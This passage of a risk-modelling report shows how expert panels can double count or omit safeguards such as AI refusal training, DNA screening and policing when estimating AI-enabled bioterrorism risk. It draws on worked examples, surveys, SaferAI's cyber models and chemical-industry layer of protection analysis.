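Suppose the risk without a safeguard is R. The correct estimate with it is R × q, where q is the safeguard's pass-through probability. If the panels between them credit the safeguard k times, the model gives R × q^k. Dividing the model's figure by the correct one gives the error factor:

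estimated risk / true risk = q^(k − 1)

| Pass-through probability | Omitted (k = 0) | Counted twice (k = 2) | Counted three times (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 times too high | 1.1 times too low | 1.2 times too low |
| 0.5 | 2 times too high | 2 times too low | 4 times too low |
| 0.1 | 10 times too high | 10 times too low | 100 times too low |

Double counting or omitting a safeguard changes the estimate little if the safeguard barely works, and most if it is highly effective. If one panel has already given a safeguard full credit and another adds a partial credit of 0.8, the estimate is 0.8 times what it should be, whatever the value of q.

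When panels get several safeguards wrong, the error factors multiply. In the invented bioterrorism model, q was 0.3 for refusal training, 0.5 for DNA screening and 0.4 for policing, and the product of the three is 0.06.

| Treatment of the three safeguards | Epidemics per year | Roughly one every | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All omitted | 0.0144 | 70 years | 17 times too high |
| Each counted once | 0.000864 | 1,200 years | none |
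| All counted twice | 0.0000518 | 19,000 years | 17 times too low |

The highest figure is about 278 times the lowest, even though the panels agree on how well each safeguard works. All three panels could plausibly err in the same direction, because the integrator usually writes one set of instructions for everybody.

Both errors change the estimate by the same factor, but omission changes it by a much larger amount. Omission adds 0.0135 epidemics a year to the correct figure, while double counting subtracts only 0.0008. If an agency commissioned two models, one with each error, and took the ordinary average, it would get 0.0072, more than eight times the correct figure. The geometric mean would be exactly right, but only because the two errors happen to change the estimate by the same factor in opposite directions.

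### Errors that cancel

Each of the three safeguards can be omitted, counted once or counted twice, which makes 27 combinations, only one of them correct. Of the other 26, eight give totals that are off by less than a factor of two.

In one of these eight cases, two panels count the effect of policing and none counts the effect of refusal training. The total is 0.0144 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.00115 epidemics a year, which is a third too high. The model's errors in the value of each safeguard are much larger.

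| Quantity | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemics per year | 0.00115 | 0.00086 |
| Rise in risk without refusal training | none | 3.3-fold |
| Rise in risk without policing | 6.25-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Rise in risk without DNA screening | 2-fold | 2-fold |

Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. Stricter refusal training would lower its q from 0.3 to 0.15 and halve the risk. More police work would lower the q of policing from 0.4 to 0.3 and cut the risk by a quarter. In the faulty model, the refusal programme achieves nothing and the police programme cuts the risk by 44%, so a government relying on that model would fund the less effective programme.

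After the government has spent the money, the model's total of 0.000648 is exactly right, because the missing factor of 0.3 for refusals now cancels the extra factor of 0.3 for policing.

Errors that cancel today can also stop cancelling. Suppose somebody publishes an easy jailbreak before any of this spending, and the q of refusal training rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The true risk triples to 0.0026. The model omits refusal training, so its total stays at 0.00115, less than half the true figure.

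### Safeguards that act only on AI help

The error is smaller when the safeguard affects only part of the risk. Refusal training, for example, reduces only the uplift, so counting it more than once can't bring the estimate below the baseline risk.

In Righetti's model, AI assistance raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%, an uplift of 0.9 percentage points. If developers add safeguards with an illustrative q of 0.3, and these also remove the same share of the extra attempts AI would inspire, the correct total is 0.15% + 0.3 × 0.9%, or 0.42%. The table compares this with an equally strong safeguard that acts on every route, such as a new vaccine programme.

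| What the new safeguard acts on | Counted once | Counted twice | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only help from AI | 0.42% | 0.23% | 1.05% |
| Every route | 0.32% | 0.09% | 1.05% |

Counting the vaccine programme twice makes the estimate 3.3 times too low, the full error factor. Counting the AI safeguards twice makes it only 1.8 times too low. In general, if s is the share of the correct total that comes through the safeguard, the error factors are:

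counted twice: 1 − s(1 − q)

omitted: 1 + s(1/q − 1)

For the AI safeguards, s is 0.27/0.42, or 0.64. These formulas also apply to a safeguard that affects only one group of attackers, or only those who use one company's AI model.

With Righetti's figures, double counting an AI safeguard understates the risk by at most a factor of 1.8, when q is about 0.27. The error is smaller for a weaker safeguard because the second credit is small, and for a stronger one because the first credit has already removed most of the uplift. The error from omission grows steadily as the safeguard improves. A perfect AI safeguard would bring the risk down to 0.15%, but a model that omitted it would still give 1.05%, which is seven times too high.

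This limit applies only to the total. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model may care about the uplift alone, which is 0.27 percentage points when the risk model counts the safeguards once, 0.08 when it counts them twice and 0.9 when it omits them. Double counting divides the uplift by the full factor of 3.3, and omission multiplies it by the same factor.

The reverse holds for a safeguard that acts equally on every route. If an analyst counts existing DNA screening twice, with a q of 0.5 both at baseline and in the AI scenario, Righetti's two figures fall to 0.075% and 0.525%. The uplift is half what it should be, but AI still multiplies the risk by seven. An accounting error can therefore distort an estimate of the number of deaths without changing the estimate of how many times riskier AI makes the world.

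### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths, under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

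| Assumption | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and a DNA screening law | 0.4% |

The AI safeguards in the last row were protection against jailbreaks and a rule against making the most advanced models downloadable. Each person estimated the whole risk, so the safeguards' effects did not have to be divided between panels, although an individual could still have counted an effect twice.

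Together, the two measures have a credit of 0.4/1.25, or 0.32. If an official multiplies the 0.4% by 0.32 again, unaware that the forecast already includes both measures, the result is 0.13%, less than half the experts' baseline. An official who omits both measures gets 1.25%, nearly ten times the 0.13%.

The 0.4% figure fits very different splits of the reduction between the two measures. The law could cut risk on every route to 32% of its previous level while the AI safeguards did nothing, since 1.25% × 0.32 is 0.4%. Or the law could do nothing while the AI safeguards removed 89% of the uplift, since 0.3% + 0.11 × 0.95% is also about 0.4%. To take a credit for screening from this survey, an integrator would need a separate forecast for the screening law.

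With a forecast for each measure alone, the integrator can test whether their credits multiply. The prediction for both together is:

(forecast with AI safeguards alone × forecast with the law alone) / forecast with neither

The separate forecasts in this table are invented, and the last column compares the prediction with the experts' 0.4%.

| AI safeguards alone | Screening law alone | Predicted for both | Experts' joint forecast is |
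|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.40% | the same |
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.24% | higher |
| 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.64% | lower |

A joint forecast above the prediction could mean that the two measures tend to stop the same people, or that neither measure affects part of the risk. If 0.2 percentage points come from laboratory accidents, which neither measure affects, the integrator should multiply only the remaining risk. In the second row, that gives 0.3 × 0.4/1.05, or 0.11%. Adding back the accidents brings the prediction to 0.31%, which closes nearly half the gap without assuming any overlap between the measures.

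A joint forecast below the prediction suggests that each measure makes the other more effective. Refusals, for example, can make DNA screening more effective by withholding advice on how to get past it. But experts would also produce this pattern if they reasoned loosely that two serious measures should return the risk to about its original level. Like other comparisons of medians, this test is more reliable when the integrator applies it to each expert separately.

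Even a perfect match would not prove that the measures are independent, because overlap between them could offset a benefit from combining them. The integrator should not split the 0.32 further without more evidence. The AI half of the package consists of two safeguards, closed models and jailbreak protection, and the second depends partly on the first.

### The follow-up survey

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a second survey, of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents forecast the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before they knew them, and then estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

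Most respondents expected novices to do much better than they did. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the three core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with both the internet and AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists made the largest error. Their median forecast for the AI group was 40%, nearly eight times the actual figure. In a model with separate panels, they would be the obvious people to estimate the laboratory node. Their error is larger than most of the accounting errors above, although 17 virologists are a small sample and only four people in the AI group completed the tasks.

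The median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.3%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents saw the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

The respondents also imagined a repeat of the trial with newer AI models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Parry and colleagues call this a doubling, though the rounded medians give a factor of 2.3. If half of the participants succeeded, the median estimate was 1.3%.

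If an integrator multiplied the outbreak risk by five because laboratory success had risen fivefold, the result would be 1.5%, more than double what the forecasters expected. The difference has at least two possible explanations, which have opposite consequences for safeguards.

Perhaps a third of the 0.3% comes from novices, and the rest from accidents, governments and trained scientists. If the novices' 0.1% rises fivefold, the total becomes 0.2% + 5 × 0.1%, or 0.7%. A tenfold rise gives 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%.

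Alternatively, all of the risk might come from novices, and the forecasters might expect developers' safeguards, which the trial partly switched off, to block two-thirds of the help. A fivefold rise would then add 0.4 percentage points instead of 1.2, for a total of 0.7% again. A tenfold rise would also give the same prediction as before, 1.2%.

The medians are consistent with both explanations. If the first is right, the 0.7% leaves out developers' safeguards, and an integrator should lower the uplift to account for them. With a q of 0.3, that gives 0.3% + 0.3 × 0.4%, or 0.42%. If the second is right, the 0.7% already includes the safeguards, and the same calculation would count them twice. Only the respondents could settle this, by saying which safeguards they had assumed. Other explanations are possible, such as a belief that AI helps people in the laboratory who would then fail at later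 steps.

Comparing the two surveys raises a similar problem. In the first, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025 according to TIME, the median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on the troubleshooting test. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, though most respondents had not expected this until after 2030. Yet follow-up respondents, who answered after August 2025, put the risk at 0.3%, the same as the first group's baseline. They may have credited safeguards that developers had added by then, thought the test less important than the first group did, or not known the result.

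### Comparison with the uncertainty in the estimates

Righetti's 90% intervals are wide enough to hide most of these errors. The upper bound is 70 times the lower bound at baseline and 85 times with AI assistance. The earlier examples were off by a factor of two for double-counted screening, 2.5 for checks that tend to stop the same people, and about three for panels split over a strong safeguard.

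Such errors still matter. Murray and colleagues note that experts' confidence intervals cover their uncertainty only "within the bounds of the model". If a virologist estimates that novices succeed between 2% and 20% of the time, that range covers uncertainty about the novices' success rate, but not the chance that another panel has also counted the effect of DNA screening.

Adding experts reduces random error but not bias. If individual estimates typically scatter around their centre by a factor of four, the geometric mean of 16 independent estimates scatters by a factor of only 1.4. But if the panels have counted a safeguard with a q of 0.5 twice, the centre is still half what it should be, and the smaller scatter makes the answer look precise. In the follow-up survey, the forecasts moved much closer together after people saw the trial's results and each other's answers, but this convergence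 would not have removed any mistake they shared.

Agreement between studies offers only limited reassurance. The medians of Righetti's reviewers were lower than his own figures by factors of 1.5 and 1.75, and he describes the two sets as similar. Double-counting a safeguard with a q of 0.5 would shift an estimate by more than either factor. The sources also overlap, because Righetti co-wrote the 2025 survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended his five superforecasters based on their answers to it. If these people tend to account for safeguards in the same way, their estimates can agree and still be biased.

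The events are too rare for anyone to find out how far these errors move the estimate by waiting for outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, considers using AI systems in place of scarce experts. It describes calibration against real outcomes as unresolved, and adds that even the human estimates are an uncertain standard because groups of experts disagree.

An analyst is more likely to notice an accounting error in the middle of a model than at the end. Righetti's interval for the number of people capable of an attack runs from 23,000 to 405,000, a factor of about 18. His interval for expected deaths runs from 146 to 35,000 a year, a factor of about 240. The number of capable people already accounts for DNA screening and policing, so counting either safeguard twice would be easier to notice in that narrower interval.

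### What double counting does to a simulation

Righetti's intervals come from a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 runs. In each run, a computer draws a random value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values. Uncertainty about a safeguard's strength should add to the spread of the results only once.

Suppose the risk without a safeguard has a median of 1% a year and a 90% interval that spans a factor of 70. The safeguard's q has a median of 0.3 and a 90% interval from 0.15 to 0.6. If all the ranges are lognormal, the results are:

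| Treatment of the safeguard | Median risk | 90% interval | Factor between the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | 1% | 0.12%–8.4% | 70 |
| Counted once | 0.3% | 0.032%–2.8% | 87 |
| Counted twice, with separate random values | 0.09% | 0.009%–0.93% | 108 |
| Counted twice, with the same random value | 0.09% | 0.007%–1.1% | 160 |

Omitting a safeguard makes the estimate too high and its interval too narrow, while double counting one makes the estimate too low and widens the interval. A reader might mistake the extra width for caution, even though the upper end is about a third of what it should be. The double count in the Swiss earthquake study also widened the interval, but it did not lower the central estimate.

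Separate panels usually produce the separate random values in the third row, because an integrator who doesn't know that two estimates include the same screening system has no reason to link them. In half of the runs, the simulation will then draw a stronger-than-average value for screening at one node and a weaker-than-average value at the other, although a single system can't be both. If the second panel lowers its estimate without widening its range, the end-to-end interval spans the same factor as in the correct model, so its width doesn't reveal the error.

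### Decisions near a threshold

An error that is small compared with the uncertainty interval can still reverse a decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Righetti, who gives the financial threshold as $100 billion, concludes that his AI scenario meets this definition. The scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about $8.75 million each, for a total of about $105 billion.

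| Treatment of developer safeguards with q = 0.3 | Extra expected deaths per year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in Righetti's figure | 12,000 | $105 billion |
| Counted once | 3,600 | $32 billion |
| Counted twice | 1,080 | $9 billion |

The financial estimate exceeds $100 billion only if the calculation omits the safeguards, as Righetti's deliberately does. An official who mistook his result for the risk after safeguards would wrongly conclude that the AI model exceeds the financial threshold. The correct estimate of deaths is well within the thousands, but double counting the safeguards lowers it almost to the lower boundary of that range.

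A company might object that its definition describes harm that has happened, whereas these figures are averages over many possible years, most with no epidemic. A single epidemic in Righetti's model kills 2.5 million people on average, which would easily meet the definition. Whoever sets the threshold for a decision therefore has to specify whether it applies to expected harm or to the probability of a disaster.

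Some decisions depend on the chance that the risk exceeds a limit. With a lognormal distribution that has Righetti's central value of 1.05% and an interval spanning a factor of 85, the chance that the true annual risk exceeds a limit of 1% is 51%. If the panels count a safeguard with a q of 0.5 twice, that chance falls to 32%, and if they omit the safeguard, it rises to 71%. A regulator who acts when the chance is above 50% would therefore act if the safeguard were omitted but not if it were counted twice.

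The same double count has a larger proportional effect on the chance of very high risks. It halves the central estimate, but it cuts the chance that the annual risk is above 10% by a factor of more than three, from 4.8% to 1.5%. The error hardly matters for a limit of 0.01%, which is far below the central estimate, because the chance of exceeding that limit is above 99.8% with or without the double count.

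## How should safeguards be assigned so that each counts once?

The integrator can prevent most of these errors by deciding, before any panel answers, which panel will account for each safeguard. The several ways to divide the work differ in how much effort they take and in what the experts have to imagine. Numbers below are invented unless they have a source.

### Leaving safeguards out of every node

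In one design, every panel makes its estimates as if there were no safeguards, and each safeguard gets its own node, assigned to a single panel. Anyone can then see how much credit each safeguard gets, and the integrator knows which number to change when a developer strengthens its refusals.

SaferAI's cybersecurity models follow half of this design. They assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, which amounts to setting q at 1. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* explains that the models could include the chance that an attacker gets this access. SaferAI left this factor out because even leading AI models were still prone to jailbreaking, but expects it to matter more as safeguards improve.

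The panel that owns a safeguard has to know which attackers to consider. In the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers, the right credit for the check was 0.65, although it let through only 26% of all attackers. The integrator should therefore ask the panel how often the check lets through attackers who would succeed at every other step. People who run such checks know their customers but not how skilled they are in the laboratory, so they will probably report 0.26 unless the question specifies this group.

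The design works badly when experts can't imagine the safeguard's absence. AI developers can build and test a version of a model that doesn't refuse, and DNA suppliers can picture filling every order. But nobody has experience of a modern society without police. Such a society would be so different from ours that records of past plots would be little help to a terrorism researcher estimating how many people in it would plan attacks.

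### Leaving safeguards in every node

Alternatively, the integrator can give every panel the same written description of the world on a stated date, including the AI models on sale, the screening rules and the police's powers, and ask for safeguards-on estimates. This suits experts who work from experience or historical records, because both already reflect safeguards. The model also needs no separate safeguard nodes, so the integrator cannot forget to include one.

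Giving every panel the same description of the safeguards doesn't prevent double counting by itself. Virologists who read that suppliers screen orders may lower their estimate for laboratory work. To avoid this, their question has to be about someone who already has the correct DNA. Screening can't stop that person, although it may have affected what kind of person gets that far. When every node starts where the previous one ended, the integrator can use the chain rule to multiply the safeguards-on estimates.

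If a policymaker wants to know how much one safeguard reduces risk, the panels have to answer again using a description that leaves it out, because the model has no separate number for that safeguard. With three safeguards, removing one at a time takes four descriptions, including the original, and covering every combination takes eight. This design is therefore better for estimating today's total risk than for choosing between programmes.

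### One group of experts for every node

SaferAI keeps the same experts for a whole model because, as Murray and colleagues explain, many estimates benefit when the expert has also made the others. The experts can also remember which safeguards they have already credited.

The drawback is that this requires a lot of work from experts. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its study of how AI changes the risk of cyberattacks, and nine accepted. They worked on one model, of ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, giving 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight models, SaferAI used an AI system to simulate the experts.

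Biology would be harder, because Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to know both biology and AI than both cybersecurity and AI. If a field had 20 suitable people who accepted at the same rate, the integrator would get four. People who know both fields may also know less about any one step, although specialists can be wrong too. The virologists made the largest error in forecasting the laboratory trial described earlier.

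Using a single group of experts doesn't guarantee consistency either. One of SaferAI's nine experts gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline for attackers without it, and seems to have ignored the baseline.

A compromise that takes less work is to keep separate panels and have a few people read all the questions and answers. If five panels split SaferAI's ten quantities equally, each expert would make 10 estimates per round instead of 50. Asking for every estimate both with and without a safeguard would raise that to 20. The panels would also need to meet, as the PEGASOS groups did in their six workshops on interfaces.

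### SaferAI's rules for choosing nodes

Careful model design can prevent some double counting before estimation begins. Besides excluding nodes that repeat an earlier way of failing, Murray and colleagues leave out steps that an attack can succeed without. They also avoid steps whose outcome would change the attacker's path, and they don't split a step when the available data describe only its overall result.

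Defence evasion could overlap with almost every other step in the cybersecurity models. In some of them, SaferAI left it out or set its chance of success to 100%, because the estimates for other steps already covered whether the attacker escaped detection. Each alarm then counts only at the step where it might go off.

SaferAI sometimes treated reconnaissance and preparation the same way. An attacker who fails to prepare never launches an attack, so failed preparation lowers the estimated number of attempts, while good preparation raises the estimated chance of success at later steps. If AI helps criminals research their victims, the experts on the phishing step have to raise their figure, or the model omits the effect. Separate panels need written instructions to do this, while a single group can keep it in mind.

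SaferAI also asks its experts which existing defences a more capable AI would help attackers overcome and which would remain effective. For example, a rule that two employees must approve every payment might still stop attackers who have better malware. When the panels are separate, this question also helps because experts have to name the safeguards they are counting, which makes the table of safeguards and nodes much easier to fill in.

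SaferAI's instruction to estimate each step assuming the attacker succeeded at the previous one needs tightening for use elsewhere. The instruction is sufficient if nobody can reach a step without passing all the earlier ones, but SaferAI notes that its steps need not follow the order of a real attack. Suppose the skilled and unskilled attackers face a third check like the first two. It is passed by 86% of those who passed both earlier checks, but by only 65% of those known only to have passed the second. Using 65% instead of 86% lowers the estimated chance of passing all three from 15% to 11%. A safer wording is "given that the attacker has succeeded at every earlier step".

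Murray and colleagues expect more people to attempt an attack as success becomes likelier, but they acknowledge that they don't model this link. Righetti allowed for it, but separate panels would miss it unless the terrorism researchers saw the other panels' results before giving a final attempt rate.

When the simulated experts estimated attempts, one reason they gave for expecting little increase in attacks per criminal was a greater risk of detection by law enforcement. A separate policing panel would need to know this before adding its own credit for policing.

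### A node for attacker skill

When several steps depend on the same factor, the modeller can give that factor its own node that feeds them all. Murray and colleagues suggest this for attacker skill. In the two-attacker example, the node would set the share of skilled attackers at 20%. Each panel would give one estimate for skilled attackers and another for the rest, and the integrator would multiply within each group, then add the groups together. This gives the correct 0.17 instead of 0.068. The integrator can also calculate the effect of losing a check by removing it from both groups.

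But it doubles the number of questions, and every panel has to mean the same thing by "skilled". Suppose the virologists picture the fifth of attackers who are best in the laboratory, and the counter-terrorism officers picture the fifth who are best at hiding. If the two talents are unrelated, the true figure is 0.068, and the estimate with the skill node is two and a half times that. A description such as "has worked in a virology laboratory for at least two years" would be safer than the label "skilled".

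A skill node also doesn't prevent two panels from crediting the same safeguard. If both panels lower their figures for skilled and unskilled attackers because of DNA screening, the model counts screening twice for each group.

SaferAI's cybersecurity models already contain a shared cause of another kind. The AI system's benchmark score is an input to several steps, so a more capable system changes all of them together. For cases where modellers can't identify the shared cause, Murray and colleagues mention copulas, formulas that link estimates without changing the range of any one of them. They left copulas out of the cybersecurity models for simplicity.

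### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers assign credit more strictly, using a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), developed the method and published a book on it in 2001. According to AIChE's overview of a later CCPS book, LOPA combines the frequency of a cause with the chance that each independent protection layer fails, using deliberately conservative rules. If a pump fails once in ten years, and two layers fail 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 100, the accident should happen once in 10,000 years.

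According to *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note by the consultancy Primatech that also lists the CCPS criteria, a safeguard must pass at least three tests to receive credit. It must be effective, meaning that it prevents the harm when it works as designed. It must be independent of whatever started the incident and of the other credited layers. For instance, if an operator's mistake starts the incident, an alarm that needs the same operator to respond gets no credit. The safeguard must also be auditable, so that somebody can check periodically that it still works as well as claimed. CCPS also requires a formal process for reviewing changes to a safeguard, which would be useful for AI models whose refusal rates shift within weeks.

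When one cause could disable several safeguards, the analyst credits only one of them. This can be the one most likely to fail, which is the cautious choice, or the one that would have to act first. HSL (2016), the British safety regulator's laboratory, says that LOPA's rules guard against such dependent failures and support IEC 61511, the international standard on automatic safety systems.

Kenexis, another consultancy, gives an example of what happens without the rule. A compressor had four automatic shutdowns, triggered by liquid level, vibration, motor current and pressure. The team studying it credited each with reducing risk a thousandfold, or a trillionfold in total. But all four stopped the compressor through the same motor starter, and most or all shared a controller. Kenexis judged the correct reduction to be at most a hundredfold. Its rule of thumb is that a safety system can be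 credited only once per scenario.

The limit has exceptions. Extra sensors can make a single layer more reliable, which is how Kenexis gets from a tenfold reduction to a hundredfold one. IEC 61511 also allows some credit for protective functions in a plant's ordinary control system. An analyst may claim up to two such layers if the control system didn't start the incident, and one if it did, provided the layers are sufficiently independent. AIChE says a limited number of situations require analysts to consider two failures at once, which they often refuse to do, calling it "double jeopardy".

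People make mistakes even with written tests. *Is It Really an Independent Protection Layer?* reports frequent confusion about the required attributes over more than 15 years of LOPA work. An integrator should therefore expect to send panels a rule and then check how they apply it.

LOPA can also go wrong when estimates use different boundaries. AIChE warns that analysts can't estimate the probability of death separately from the probability that somebody is present, because both depend on the size of the area considered. Suppose somebody is within 10 metres of a leak 10% of the time and would have an 80% chance of dying there. Within 50 metres, the figures are 40% and 20%. Multiplying either pair gives 8%, but multiplying the presence figure for the large area by the death figure for the small one gives 32%. Two AI risk panels could make the same mistake if the first estimated the chance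 that somebody finishes a virus and the second assumed that the finished virus was ready to spread.

LOPA's caution is less suitable for comparing policies. If two checks tend to stop the same attackers, crediting only one makes the risk estimate too high, by about 50% in the earlier example. A plant manager deciding whether to install another valve may accept that error, but a government using the estimate to decide whether to fund the second check would wrongly conclude that the check achieves nothing.

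The auditability test is also hard to apply to policing. Testers can send dangerous requests to an AI model or place trial orders with a DNA supplier, but they can't run a realistic series of terrorist plots to see how many the police catch. An analyst who applied the test strictly would give policing no credit as a separate layer, even though it clearly affects how many plots begin and succeed.

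### Limits on joint credit

Nuclear safety analysts face a similar problem when an accident would require mistakes by several operators. Multiplying the error probabilities can give an implausibly small number, because the operators may share bad training or a misleading instrument. Analysts therefore often set a minimum for the joint probability, commonly 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.

The usual objection is that such floors are arbitrary, since no record of accidents is long enough to show where they should be set. Floors can also distort a large model. If the floor is 1 in 100,000 and 1,000 combinations of errors are each far less likely than that, raising them all to the floor makes their probabilities add up to 1 in 100.

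An AI risk model could set a floor on the combined credit for all its safeguards, which would limit the error from double counting but not from omission. In the invented bioterrorism model, the correct combined credit is 0.06, and counting every safeguard twice gives 0.0036. A floor of 0.01 would reduce that error from a factor of 17 to a factor of 6. But a floor of 0.1 would make the correct estimate two-thirds too high, and the model would show no benefit from halving the q of screening.

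A floor is easier to defend if the integrator names the shared cause behind it. In the earlier example, a common flaw disables all three layers 2% of the time, so the 2% floor comes from an estimate that experts can dispute. A floor is useful as a warning to look for double counting, but it shouldn't replace the search.

### A worked assignment

For the invented bioterrorism model, a mixture of these designs works better than any one of them. For refusal training and DNA screening, experts give safeguards-off estimates, and separate nodes then account for each safeguard. Policing stays in the attempt rate because experts can't easily remove its effect from that estimate. It also gets a conditional credit, which covers only the people it stops after they have started.

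Each panel receives the same dated description of the world and the questions below. In every question after the first, "these people" means those who have succeeded at every earlier step.

| Panel | Question | What to assume | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism researchers | How many people a year start work on an attack with an AI system's help? | All safeguards operate as now. Include people who later fail or are arrested | 2 |
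| AI evaluators | What share of these people would get useful help if the AI model never refused? | Nobody is arrested | 0.5 |
| AI evaluators | What share of these people would still get that help from the model as released? | They can rephrase requests and try again | 0.3 |
| DNA-supply specialists | What share of these people would get the DNA if suppliers filled every order? | They have the AI's advice. Nobody is arrested | 0.8 |
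| DNA-supply specialists | What share of these people would still get it with today's screening? | As above. They can try other suppliers | 0.5 |
| Virologists | What share of these people would make the virus? | They have the correct DNA and the AI's help. Nobody is arrested | 0.1 |
| Counter-terrorism officers | What share of these people would release the virus if the police never found them? | The virus is ready to use | 0.9 |
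| Counter-terrorism officers | What share of these people would the police fail to stop at any stage? | Count arrests from the start of the plot onwards | 0.4 |
| Epidemiologists | What is the chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people? | Health services respond as now | 0.2 |

The product is 0.000864 epidemics a year, the same as when each safeguard counts once. The condition "if the police never found them" is much easier to picture than a country without police, because it describes a plotter who got lucky in today's world.

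AI evaluators account for the effect of refusal training. The integrator checks that the 0.3 figure applies to people who keep trying, not to single requests, and only to this AI-assisted route. The integrator then counts people who continue without AI after a refusal in the baseline risk, and adds a separate route for those who switch to an unguarded model.

Only the DNA-supply specialists estimate the effect of screening, and the integrator checks that their estimate of 0.5 accounts for AI advice. A supplier may also report a refused order to the police. The integrator can then use LOPA's option of crediting whichever safeguard acts first. If the refusal ended the attempt, screening gets the credit, and the officers count only arrests of people who would otherwise have released a virus.

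The officers account for arrests, and the terrorism researchers account for deterrence. The integrator checks that the researchers' count of 2 includes foiled plots, because multiplying by the officers' 0.4 removes them later. The officers' figure also has to describe capable attackers. Suppose the police stop 60 of every 100 plotters, but only two of the five who could have made and released a virus. The officers should then enter 0.6 instead of 0.4, which makes the estimated risk 50% higher.

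After the panels have answered, the integrator asks each one how its figures would change if one safeguard were removed. Without screening, the virologists' 0.1 might fall, because less able people would reach the laboratory. If it rises instead, the virologists have credited screening despite their instructions, and the integrator should ask them to answer again for someone who already has the DNA. The terrorism researchers' figure may rise, but only because fewer people would be put off trying.

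The same assignment shows which experts to consult when a safeguard changes. If a new law makes screening stricter, the DNA-supply specialists revise their estimate of 0.5. The terrorism researchers then consider whether fewer people would start, and the virologists and officers consider whether those who still get the DNA are more capable than before. The epidemiologists can keep their estimate of 0.2 unless the change also affects which virus an attacker would release.
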